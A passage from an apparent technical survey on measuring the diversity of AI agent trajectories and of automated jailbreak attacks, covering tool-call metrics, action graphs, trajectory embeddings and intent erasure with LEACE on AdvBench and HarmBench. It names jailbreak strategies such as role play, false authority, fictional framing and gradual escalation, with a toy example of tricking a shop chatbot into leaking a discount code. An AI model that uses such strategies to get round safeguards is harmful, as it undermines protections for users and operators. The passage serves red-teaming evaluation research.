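A useful check is to summarise each conversation twice, with some randomness in the model's output or a slightly reworded question. Suppose two summaries of the same conversation are 0.05 apart on average, while summaries of different conversations are 0.20 apart. The score then mostly reflects differences between conversations. If the first figure were 0.15, much of the score would be noise from the summariser. The published experiments don't settle how large this noise is, because Zhong and colleagues kept their summaries fixed across repetitions, and Jung and colleagues report single runs with randomness set to the minimum. Stable summaries can still be wrong if the model omits the same thing every time.

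An odd-one-out test can reveal such errors. In Cohen and colleagues' version, a person or language model sees five summaries from one group and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guesses are right one time in six. Large groups tend to make the task harder because their members are less alike, so results are comparable only between groupings of similar size.

Two changes would make the test more suitable for escalation paths. The judge should read the transcripts, because it can't tell from a summary what was left out. The instructions should also tell the judge to compare how the users proceed, whereas Cohen and colleagues' prompt focuses on intent and topic. A researcher could then select two conversations that the score places close together and a third that it places far away. Given P, R and Q, the judge should pick Q as the odd one out. If judges rarely agree with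 the score over many such trios, the summaries are probably missing something.

A more systematic test needs known groups of conversations, which can be synthetic. For the shop example, a researcher could describe the paths of P, Q and T in general terms and have a language model write several dialogues for each path, some about the discount code and others about early access to a sale. A good representation should place dialogues with the same path but different goals closer together than dialogues with the same goal but different paths.

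The model should work from the descriptions, not from sample dialogues. When Jung and colleagues gave the model a transcript to imitate, it often copied the sentence structure and the order of speakers, which made the match too easy. Using different models for writing and summarising is also better, since a single model may overlook the same details in both tasks. Synthetic conversations may still be milder than real attacks. Jung and colleagues' simulated debates contained noticeably less vulgar and explicit language than the real ones, so a researcher should also check some real transcripts by hand.

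## Representing tool-use trajectories

Every method described so far also works on an agent's run, since a program can convert the run to text. But the run contains an exact record of what the agent did. Each action consists of a tool name and arguments, such as an order number, and each observation is what the tool returned. Researchers can compare these records without an encoder or a summary.

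Suppose the shop's chatbot can now look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds. In two runs it tells the customer, in almost the same words, that the refund is on its way, but it reads the policy in only one of them. Embeddings of the messages would be close together, even though the runs differ in the way that matters to the shop. Message embeddings can also be far apart when the tool calls are exactly the same, as when one chatbot is chatty and another is terse.

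Agent runs also contain a lot of machine output, such as file contents and logs, which the agent didn't write and which can exceed an encoder's context window. Every task also requires some steps in all runs. For example, no agent can refund an order without calling the refund tool. If eight out of ten calls are required, two runs that differ in the other two still share 80% of their calls.

### Counting and comparing tool calls

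Some scores don't use the text at all. *DIVE* (2026), which describes a way to generate varied training tasks for tool-using agents, counts the distinct sequences of tool calls in a dataset. Its own set of 48,000 trajectories contains 25,084 distinct sequences, about twenty times as many as the 1,231 in Gen-DR, a comparison set of the same size. The gap is only about twofold when counting distinct graphs of how the calls depend on each other, with 39,810 in DIVE's set and 19,442 in Gen-DR. Gen-DR's runs use fewer than two kinds of tool per task on average, so their sequences often coincide even when information passes between the calls in different ways. However, a language model inferred the graphs, and its inconsistencies may have made some identical structures look different.

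Such counts treat two runs as different whether they differ in one call or in all of them. The entropy of complete paths, which *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes as one signal for monitoring agents, does the same. If 100 long runs are all unique, both scores are at their maximum, even if the runs are nearly identical. The paper also proposes the entropy of the tools used, which is high when an agent spreads its calls evenly over many tools. But that score stays high if every run repeats the same varied sequence.

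Edit distance takes the size of the differences into account. Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe a toolkit that tests customer-facing agents with simulated users. For n runs with the same user goal, they compute

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{\text{edit}(s_i, s_j)}{\max(|s_i|, |s_j|)}$$

where s_i is the sequence of calls in run i and |s_i| is its length. The score is 0 if all the runs make the same calls and at most 1.

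Two calls match only if both the tool and its arguments are the same, which can exaggerate variety. Suppose the chatbot looks up an order, reads the policy and issues a refund for two customers with different order numbers. The distance between the two runs is 0 if only tool names count, but 2/3 if arguments also count. This may be why the shopping agent in Lu and colleagues' experiments scored between 0.92 and 0.97, which leaves little room to tell sets of runs apart. An agent that helped students with exams scored between 0.62 and 0.68.

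Lu and colleagues suggest that this kind of score can indicate, with little effort, how well a set of simulated users exposes an agent's failures. They compared three simulators, which called software functions, operated the web page, or did both. They tested each simulator in four settings, pairing two agents with two models playing the user. In every setting, ranking the simulators by edit distance gave the same order as ranking them by the number of distinct failures they exposed.

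That is encouraging, but each setting had only three simulators, and the relationship doesn't hold between models. With the shopping agent, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.97 and exposed 55 failures when it could do both, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 and exposed 64 when it could only call functions.

### Leaving out the steps that a task forces

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether some agents behave alike because of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Shared behaviour is evidence of distillation only where the agents could have acted differently, so the paper separates the tools a task requires from those an agent chooses to use.

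To cancel a flight, every agent has to call the cancellation tool. Some agents also look up the reservation's details to double-check. The cancellation tool is mandatory and says nothing about an agent's habits, while the lookup is optional and does. In general, the mandatory tools for task t are those that every successful model used, and the optional tools are those that some successful models used and others did not:

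$$F_t = \bigcap_{M \in S_t} \text{Tools}(M, t), \qquad O_t = \bigcup_{M \in S_t} \text{Tools}(M, t) \setminus F_t$$

Here S_t is the set of models that completed the task. Two models agree on an optional tool if both use it or both skip it. Suppose a task has three mandatory tools and two optional ones, and two models agree on only one of the optional tools. Their agreement is 0.5 for the optional tools but 0.8 for all five.

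The correction makes a large difference. Counting all tools raised the agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from other providers by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Agreement with Gemini 3 Pro rose from 66.7% to 82.5%, while agreement with Claude Opus 4.1 stayed at 87.5%, so the gap between the two shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0.

The definition depends on which models are in the pool. If all of them share an unnecessary habit, it counts as mandatory, and if one of them finds a shortcut, a tool that seemed mandatory becomes optional. Yang and colleagues recomputed the agreement 100 times after removing two other models from the pool, and the standard deviation was only 1.5% to 2.8% of the mean. The score is therefore stable when the pool loses a few models, but a pool of only two or three could give quite different results.

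### Action graphs

Agreement on optional tools is one of three parts of Action Graph Similarity (AGS). Yang and colleagues turn each run into a graph whose nodes are tool calls. A sequential edge links a call to the next one, and a dependency edge links a call to a later one that uses its result. To find dependencies, a program looks for values that appear in both one call's result and another's arguments. A language model then rejects accidental matches and values the agent already had. The model's decisions matched those of human annotators on 48 of 50 sampled edges.

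AGS is the average of three similarities:

- Optional tools: the share of optional tools on which the two models agree.
- Order habits: the cosine similarity of two vectors of three rates. These are how often an agent reads data right after changing it, how often it reads data right before changing it, and how often it retries the same tool after an error.
- Reuse of results: the cosine similarity of two vectors that contain the share of calls using an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of dependencies, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls.

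Cosine similarity is a questionable choice for the last two because it ignores the length of the vectors. If one agent reads data before and after a fifth of its changes and another does so for every change, their order habits count as identical. In the reuse vector, the chain length is a whole number while the other entries are at most 1, so chain length usually has the most effect on the similarity. If two agents both reuse results in half their calls, and neither feeds a result to several later calls, their similarity is 0.99 even if one's longest chain is two and the other's is six. This probably helps explain why 17 of the 18 models score over 80% on reuse similarity.

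### Similar words and similar actions

To compare what agents write, Yang and colleagues use a separate measure, Response Pattern Similarity (RPS). A language model first assigns each message or piece of reasoning to one of five stages: identifying the customer, asking for missing details, carrying out the task, asking for confirmation before a change, and reporting the result. For each stage that both runs contain, a model with a different prompt scores the similarity from 1 to 5, based on wording, sentence structure, layout, and how each agent's stated plans relate to its tool calls. RPS is the average of the overall scores across stages.

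Dividing runs into stages made the judge more consistent. When it scored the same case three times, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.23 to 0.26 with stages and 0.45 to 0.56 without them. However, RPS doesn't count stages that appear in only one run. If one agent asks for confirmation before cancelling a flight and another cancels it immediately, the missing confirmation doesn't lower the score, although it may be the most important difference between the runs.

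The experiment compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode. It used 50 airline tasks and 50 retail tasks from τ-Bench, and 50 telecoms tasks from its successor, τ²-Bench. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Optional tools | Order habits | Reuse of results | AGS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
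| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2, thinking | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 71.2% | 92.3% | 78.5% | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | 72.4% | 65.3% | 87.5% | 75.1% | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 2.87 |

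Of the 16 models from other providers, Kimi-K2 was the closest in both wording and tool use. But two others ranked very differently on the two measures. DeepSeek-V3.1 without thinking was fourth closest in wording but 14th in tool use, while Gemini 3 Pro was 14th in wording and fifth in tool use.

Across those 16 models, the correlation between AGS and RPS was 0.491 (p = 0.054). With so few models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8, so Yang and colleagues' description of the two signals as largely independent is too strong. The results do show that neither measure can replace the other, so a diversity score based on an agent's messages may reveal little about the variety of its actions.

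### What happened when one model learned from another

Yang and colleagues also tested the measures in a case where they knew which model had supplied the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied none of the data. A good measure of inherited behavior should show increased similarity to Claude but not to R1.

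The comparison included graph edit distance, the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another. The similarity score was 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs.

| Measure | Claude, before | Claude, after | R1, before | R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGS | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
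| Order habits | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Similarity from graph edit distance | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| RPS | 2.03 | 3.39 | 2.00 | 2.81 |

AGS rose by 0.13 for the teacher and fell by 0.05 for R1. The similarity based on graph edit distance rose by 0.23 for the teacher and 0.20 for R1, so it barely distinguished the teacher from a model that had played no part in training. This is plausibly because training made the student more competent, and competent agents share the steps the tasks require.

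A diversity score computed from complete action graphs may fall as an agent improves, even if the agent still varies everything it is free to vary.

The AGS result comes mainly from optional tools and order habits, since reuse of results rose for both models. RPS also rose for both, though more for the teacher. The test used only one student, one teacher and one control, and included only one of the paper's four baselines, graph edit distance. Evidence from models with a shared origin is also limited. Two pairs from the same provider scored 87.2% and 86.7% on AGS, and the one pair from different providers scored 81.1%.

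### From similarity between models to diversity

AGS and RPS compare two models, not the runs in a set. The part of AGS based on optional tools is the easiest to adapt. Let U_i be the set of optional tools used in run i. For n runs of an agent on the same task, a diversity score would be

$$D_t = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|U_i \,\triangle\, U_j|}{|O_t|}$$

where the numerator counts the optional tools that exactly one of the two runs uses. Suppose an agent cancels the same flight ten times, and looking up the reservation is the only optional step. If it does this in five of the runs, 25 of the 45 pairs differ and the score is 0.56. If it does so in one run, the score is 0.2, and if it always or never does so, the score is 0.

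To compare agents fairly, researchers should take the optional tools from a common pool of successful runs. Otherwise an agent that occasionally tries unusual tools would increase its own denominator. The agents should also run in the same framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In a small test on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that agreement on optional tools between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.21 in a generic framework and 0.76 in OpenHands, whose instructions encourage efficient tool use.

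The same idea could apply to red-teaming an agent. If the shop's chatbot has a tool that applies the unreleased discount, every successful attack ends with a call to that tool. Leaving that tool out would focus the score on the other tools the chatbot used to get there. But a set of tools doesn't record the order of the calls, and if most attacks lead to the same few calls, they differ mainly in the conversation, which the set doesn't capture.

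### Cleaning a run before embedding it

Tool names leave out a lot, especially for coding agents, which do most of their work through a command line and a file editor. Researchers who want to know what an agent typed and saw still need embeddings, and these easily pick up the wrong things. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, cleaned 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs of coding benchmarks before embedding them. They worked in four phases:

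1. They looked for random identifiers and boilerplate. A program replaced every letter with one symbol and every digit with another, then flagged patterns that many different strings shared, such as temporary file paths. It also flagged the most frequent strings, one of which appeared 79,431 times. The researchers reviewed both lists by hand.
2. They looked for words that were much more common in successful runs than in failed ones, or the reverse. They marked words for removal if they revealed the outcome, such as "passed", or the software project, such as the names of tools that only certain projects use. They kept words that describe what the task requires.
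3. They removed the marked words, replaced project names with a placeholder and reduced error messages to their types.
4. They trained a simple classifier to predict success from the text, before and after cleaning.

Cleaning changed the classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% to 65.7% on one dataset, 72.8% to 76.2% on another and 78.3% to 80.3% on the third. However, the classifier no longer relied on outcome words or project names. Its most informative words were now task descriptions such as "scope" and "hypothesis". The cleaned embeddings therefore probably still reflect which task an agent was working on. This does little harm when researchers compare runs on the same task, but a diversity score computed across different tasks would partly measure how varied the tasks are.

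Removing outcome words also removes information about the course of a run. "Passed" may refer to a test halfway through, and without such words it is harder to distinguish an agent whose tests pass immediately from one that has to repair its work several times. The error types preserve some of this difference. Researchers who measure diversity and don't need to hide the outcome might prefer to keep such words and remove only identifiers, boilerplate and project names.

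### A vector of 3,840 numbers

Ayyad and colleagues used Nomic Embed v1.5 to embed each step's action and observation together as a vector of 768 numbers. They then used statistics pooling, joining the mean and standard deviation of the step embeddings with the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps to form one vector of 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers.

As in the shop example, the selected steps count heavily in the combined vector. If every step vector has length 1, the squared lengths of the mean and the standard deviation add up to 1, and each selected step adds another 1. The three selected steps therefore account for three quarters of the combined vector's squared length, although agents averaged about 45 steps in the runs for which the paper reports step counts. Rescaling the five parts would easily fix this.

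The vectors were meant to make testing cheaper by letting developers run a new version of an agent on a small part of a benchmark and estimate its success rate on the whole. The best method groups tasks by how often earlier versions solved them, then selects the tasks in each group whose trajectories are closest to the group's average. The main baseline selected tasks at random from the same groups. The researchers tested both methods on 1,000 overlapping sets of 250 tasks, using earlier runs to select tasks and later runs to measure the error.

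The table shows errors in percentage points. "Models" means the later runs used other models or settings in the same framework, and "frameworks" means the framework could change too. The worst error for the random draw is that of a typical draw.

| Subset | Selection | Usual error, models | Usual error, frameworks | Worst error, models | Worst error, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random within groups | 7.5 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
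| 5% | Most typical | 6.8 | 5.9 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 5% | Most spread out | 7.2 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 10% | Random within groups | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 10% | Most typical | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 10% | Most spread out | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Selecting typical trajectories reduced the average error by 3% to 11%. With a 5% subset, one random draw in twenty had a worst error of at least 22 to 24 points, and the method cut errors of that kind by 38% to 46%. With subsets of 20% or 30%, the gain in average accuracy disappeared when frameworks changed.

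Ayyad and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps every step's embedding in order. They report that the pooled vectors matched or outperformed it in most configurations, and their main results list only the pooled figures. The ordered variant was best only among methods that ignored past outcomes. In that group, its typical error with a 10% subset was 6.3 points when models changed, compared with 4.3 for the best method overall.

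Gill and colleagues likewise found that the order of steps added little when they predicted agents' success. But the pooled vector in this comparison includes the first, middle and last steps, so it retains some information about order. The comparison shows only that the full sequence added nothing useful for predicting success.

The method that selects the most spread-out trajectories is the closest to a test of diversity, and it did only a little better than a random draw, or slightly worse. A set of outliers is a poor sample for estimating an average, so this result doesn't show that the vectors measure diversity badly. Like Gill and colleagues' predictions, the success of typical trajectories doesn't validate the vectors for measuring diversity.

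### Action categories

Agent frameworks give their tools different names, so tool calls from different frameworks can't be compared directly. A taxonomy solves this by mapping each call to a broader category. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 64,380 runs by coding agents from 43 frameworks. It mapped 184 patterns of commands and tool calls to six categories: exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility and unknown. A text search typed into the command line and a call to a framework's own search tool both count as exploration.

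To keep some context, they also record whether the previous step produced an error and which third of the run the current step falls in. This gives at most 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 labels. They then build a graph whose nodes are pairs of consecutive labels and use it to calculate, for example, how varied the pairs are and how often an agent switches back and forth between two of them. These figures describe variety within a run. To measure diversity between runs, researchers could calculate the edit distance between their label sequences.

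*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) represents a run more simply. For agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, it records the share of actions that belong to each of 15 types, such as opening, heating and examining. Another version records how often the agent went to each location. Neither version keeps the order of the actions. Two runs can also be similar in one version and different in the other, because agents that search different rooms in the same way have the same action shares but different locations.

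Any set of categories hides some differences between actions. For example, opening a project's instructions and opening a file of passwords both count as exploring. For safety work, a taxonomy may need separate categories for access to sensitive data and for actions that are hard to undo.

The same category can also mean different things in different frameworks. Ma and colleagues grouped the runs into 126 combinations of framework and model and checked how error rate related to success within each. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to in 48. Errors may be a sign that an agent is stuck, or they may come from thorough testing.

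Frameworks seem to matter more than models here. The framework explained 64% of the variation between framework-model combinations in how a run's length relates to its success, while the model family explained 10%. The 64% is inflated, since randomly shuffled framework labels explained 33% on average across the features studied, but it is still well above chance. A diversity score for runs from several frameworks could therefore mostly reflect how the frameworks are built, so researchers should calculate it separately for each framework.

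### Runs that share a beginning

Some test systems create varied runs by branching from an existing one. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, an IBM system that tests customer-service agents with simulated users. DIVERT saves the full conversation state before each user message. A language model then picks the message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behaviour most and writes three alternatives with the same intent. DIVERT embeds the alternatives, selects the one least similar to the original message and continues the conversation from that point.

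The paper measures how similar the new conversations are to the old ones, though it doesn't report a diversity score for a set of runs. Over 1,200 continuations, the average similarity to the original continuation was 0.743 after the least similar reply, 0.799 after the next and 0.849 after the most similar. Less similar replies thus seem to lead to less similar conversations. But part of this pattern could be automatic if the compared text includes the replaced message. If Nakash and colleagues compared conversations with the encoder they used for the replies, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, at its default limit of 256 tokens, the comparison would cover little beyond that message and the agent's next response.

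Choosing the least similar reply only slightly increased the number of failures found. With 12 runs per task, ordinary testing found 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens written by the agent. Branching raised this to 15.1, writing new replies to 15.8, and choosing the least similar one to 16.2. Some failures may come from simulated users that stray from their goal. On the airline tasks, a language model classified about 25% of the new messages as missing the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the original ones.

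Branched runs start with an identical opening, which on average made up between 35% and 58% of their tokens, depending on the domain, compared with under 1% for independent runs. In whole-transcript embeddings, these openings have the same effect as a shared system prompt, so runs that branch late will look the least diverse, even if they end in completely different ways. Comparing only what follows the branch avoids this problem.

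## Separating how an attack proceeds from what it asks for

Two attacks on the same goal share a topic even if their strategies differ, because both must eventually bring up the goal. Embeddings capture topic, which can hide real differences between attacks on one goal and can make a single trick look like many when an attacker applies it to many goals. Song and colleagues measured how strong this effect is, then scored ten attackers with and without the intent in the embeddings.

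### How much the intent contributes to similarity

The first measurement used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and strategies sampled from two published lists, five from Adversarial Déjà Vu and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. A language model combined requests and strategies into single prompts, and two encoders embedded the prompts. The table shows the average cosine similarity between prompts.

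| Strategy list | Encoder | Same intent, same strategy | Same intent, different strategy | Different intent, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy while keeping the intent lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13. Changing the intent while keeping the strategy lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37, two to five times as much. Song and colleagues call this intent dominance.

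The table also shows that even when the intent is fixed, a diversity score reflects wording and other details more than strategy. Prompts with the same intent but different strategies are at a cosine distance of 0.35 to 0.45. Prompts that share both are still 0.28 to 0.32 apart, so differences other than strategy account for more than 70% of the distance.

The experiment used single prompts, each written to contain a whole request. A dialogue may spread its intent over many turns, and the small talk at the start of P contains almost nothing about discount codes, so intent could matter less in early turns than it did in this experiment. The claim that intent also dominates dialogues is an inference, with some support from real attackers' scores.

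### Attacks on one goal or on many

Song and colleagues embedded only the attackers' messages and scored the attackers with the same-turn formula of Xiong and colleagues, which halves cosine distance. The within-intent score compares attacks on the same goal, which shows whether an attacker varies its repeated attempts. The across-intent score pools the attacks on all goals at each turn and is meant to show whether an attacker reuses one script across the benchmark.

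Differences in topic inflate this score, as they do any score that pools goals. With ten attacks for each of AdvBench's 520 goals, 99.8% of attack pairs have different goals.

ADV-LLM, a single-turn attacker that adds a generated suffix to each request, has a within-intent score of only 0.068 on AdvBench but an across-intent score of 0.305. Across-intent scores are higher for all ten attackers, by 0.10 to 0.24. Seven of the ten hold multi-turn conversations, so the goal evidently affects distances between dialogues too. Some of the gap could come from attackers using different strategies for different goals.

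### Intent erasure step by step

The remedy is to remove the intent from the embeddings before comparing them. Beutel and colleagues had done something similar for single-turn attacks in 2024. Song and colleagues used LEACE, a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed for removing a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from embeddings. Applied to intents, it works as follows:

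1. Label each embedding with its intent and calculate the average embedding for each intent.
2. Rescale the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
3. Find the directions in which the intents' averages differ, and move every embedding to the overall average along those directions.
4. Undo the rescaling.

In one formula, an embedding x becomes

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P \, W (x - \mu)$$

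where μ is the average of all the embeddings, W does the whitening, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the directions in which the intents differ.

Afterwards, every intent has the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues proved that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier, one that only adds up weighted coordinates, from identifying the intent better than a constant guess. They also proved that no other transformation of this kind achieves this with a smaller average squared change to the embeddings.

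If two texts are drawn independently from intents with average embeddings m₁ and m₂, their expected dot product is m₁ · m₂. Equal averages suit a diversity score because they make this expected value the same for every pair of texts, whether or not the texts share an intent. The scores here use cosine similarity, which also divides by the vectors' lengths, so the result holds only approximately.

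The shop example needs a second goal to show the effect, so suppose some users want the discount code and others want early access to a sale. Each user sends one message, with either a fictional framing or a false claim to be staff. A message's embedding is the sum of a goal vector of length 2 and a strategy vector of length 1, and all the goal and strategy vectors are perpendicular to each other. The table gives the ordinary cosine distances before and after erasure.

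| Pair of messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different strategies | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Different goals, same strategy | 0.80 | 0 |
| Different goals, different strategies | 1 | 0.33 |

Two attackers each send two messages per goal. The first uses both strategies for both goals, and the second always uses the fictional framing. Before erasure, their across-intent scores are 0.67 and 0.53, so the second attacker looks nearly as varied as the first. After erasure, the scores are 0.22 and 0.

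Erasure can also raise a within-intent score, as the first row shows, because two messages about the same code then have less in common. They still have something in common because LEACE preserves the overall average, which here contains a bit of both goals.

### Does erasure improve distances between texts?

The best independent evidence comes from ordinary documents. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a text's source or language from the embeddings of ten encoders. When they clustered summaries of bills together with newspaper articles, the clusters matched the policy topics much better after erasure. With MiniLM, the share of texts that belonged to their cluster's main topic rose from 35% to 51%. When they searched for the Italian or German counterpart of a Swiss court summary using the largest multilingual encoder,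 the first result was correct 18% of the time before erasure and 83% after.

This is encouraging because these tests also removed a dominant but unwanted difference to see whether the rest became easier to compare. But most of them removed only two or three categories. When Fan and colleagues tried to remove dozens of news sources, many with only a handful of articles, search results did not improve. Attack benchmarks have even more categories to remove, with 520 intents in AdvBench and 159 in HarmBench.

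Having many intents also causes a problem, because erasing C categories can remove all variation along up to C − 1 directions. Song and colleagues computed their scores with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose embeddings have only 384 dimensions. Erasure can remove up to 158 directions for HarmBench, but the limit for AdvBench is 519, which exceeds 384. Strict LEACE on all the AdvBench intents could therefore move every embedding to the overall average and give every attacker a diversity of 0.

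The published AdvBench scores go up to 0.36, so that did not happen. Perhaps the software ignored the weaker directions, as implementations can, or the researchers fitted the transformation on fewer intents. *CoFiBreak* doesn't say which. Either way, erasure on AdvBench may have removed much more than the intent, so I would trust the HarmBench scores more.

### What erasure leaves behind and what it damages

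LEACE guarantees nothing about classifiers with curved decision boundaries. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased facial attributes from the image embeddings of four encoders, then tried to recover them from new photographs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

For text, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also warn that nonlinear classifiers can recover what linear methods erase. Both propose stronger methods, which have to trade removing one kind of information against preserving the rest. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on diversity scores.

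These traces matter a lot for privacy, but probably less for a diversity score. An average of cosine similarities depends mostly on the averages of the embeddings, which LEACE equalises. Such a score also can't learn a curved boundary, as a neural network can.

A more practical limit is that Song and colleagues fitted one transformation on the texts of all the attackers together. This treats the attackers equally, but it equalises the intents' averages only across the pooled texts, so they may still differ within one attacker's texts. If erasure had worked fully for every attacker, within-intent and across-intent scores would be about the same. GOAT's scores on HarmBench are nearly equal, at 0.290 and 0.292, but ActorAttack's are 0.158 and 0.302. The pooled transformation may miss the people and things that ActorAttack brings into its conversations, because other attackers don't use them.

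Erasure can also remove strategies that go with particular intents. Suppose an attacker always uses the fictional framing to get the discount code and always claims to be staff to get early access. If a researcher fits LEACE on this attacker alone, its two kinds of message become identical, because each strategy always occurs with the same intent. Fitting LEACE on several attackers together helps only if the others pair strategies and intents differently.

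He et al. observed this kind of damage in chest X-rays. Of the images that showed a chest tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73.

### Rankings before and after erasure

The table gives the four versions of the score on AdvBench and the two within-intent versions on HarmBench.

| Attacker | AdvBench, within | AdvBench, within, erased | AdvBench, across | AdvBench, across, erased | HarmBench, within | HarmBench, within, erased |
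|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.212 | 0.372 | 0.243 | 0.258 | 0.277 |
| X-Teaming | 0.267 | 0.212 | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| GOAT | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.290 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.254 | 0.171 | 0.406 | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.350 | 0.393 | 0.340 | 0.219 | 0.372 |
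| Crescendo | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.290 |
| ActorAttack | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.365 | 0.210 | 0.135 | 0.158 |
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.338 | 0.174 | 0.122 | 0.171 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.098 |

TROJail's rank changes the most. On AdvBench it ranks sixth within intents and first after the intent is erased, and on HarmBench it rises from fifth to first. Crescendo has the highest across-intent score on AdvBench before erasure but ranks third afterwards, well behind CoFiBreak and TROJail.

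TROJail's rise is surprising because Xiong and colleagues designed its standard rewards for success and steady progress towards the goal, not for diversity. Its attacks may vary because many fail. On AdvBench, 45% of its first attempts succeeded against the Llama model used in training, compared with 83% for CoFiBreak. Song and colleagues don't mention excluding failures from the scores. But failure alone can't explain the rise, since Jailbreak-R1 succeeded in only 16% of first attempts and fell from fifth to seventh.

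Erasure raised all ten within-intent scores on HarmBench but lowered six of them on AdvBench. The lower scores would be expected if erasure removed too many directions on AdvBench, leaving the embeddings closer to their average. However, TROJail ranks first on both benchmarks, so this problem is unlikely to fully explain its rank.

The choice of score also affects the main claim about CoFiBreak. Song and colleagues recommend the erased versions and use the across-intent one for their main result, in which CoFiBreak leads on AdvBench. TROJail leads on AdvBench in the within-intent version, and it leads narrowly on HarmBench in both. The erased scores do support the claim that CoFiBreak and TROJail vary their messages much more than SEMA does.

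The unerased within-intent scores can also be compared with those of Xiong and colleagues, who used the same formula on HarmBench. X-Teaming and TROJail scored about the same in both papers, but ActorAttack scored 0.237 in one and 0.135 in the other, so using the same formula doesn't make scores comparable when different teams run the attackers.

### From labelled turns to a distribution

Strategies can be measured with labels instead of distances between embeddings. For training, Song and colleagues used seven broad strategies, including gradual escalation, role play, and pressure through authority or emotion. A language model processes the attacker's side of a conversation and labels each turn with the strategies it uses, which may be several or none.

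The model must support every label with a quotation of at least 15 characters from the turn. A program checks whether the quotation occurs there, and it rejected 0.7% to 1.7% of the labels. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misinterpreted.

The labels then become a distribution for each conversation. If strategy k occurs in n_{i,k} turns of conversation i, its share is

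$$p_{i,k} = \frac{n_{i,k}}{\sum_{k'} n_{i,k'}}$$

A five-turn conversation that uses role play in one turn and gradual escalation in the other four has shares of 0.2 and 0.8. The shares exclude unlabeled turns.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much such distributions differ within a set. With H for Shannon entropy, which is higher the more evenly the shares are spread, and p̄ for the average distribution of n conversations, it is

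$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

The second term distinguishes sets that have the same average distribution. Suppose every conversation in a set is half fiction and half false authority. The average distribution is evenly split, but the divergence is 0 because all the conversations are alike. If instead half the conversations use only fiction and the other half use only false authority, the average is the same but the divergence is 1 bit.

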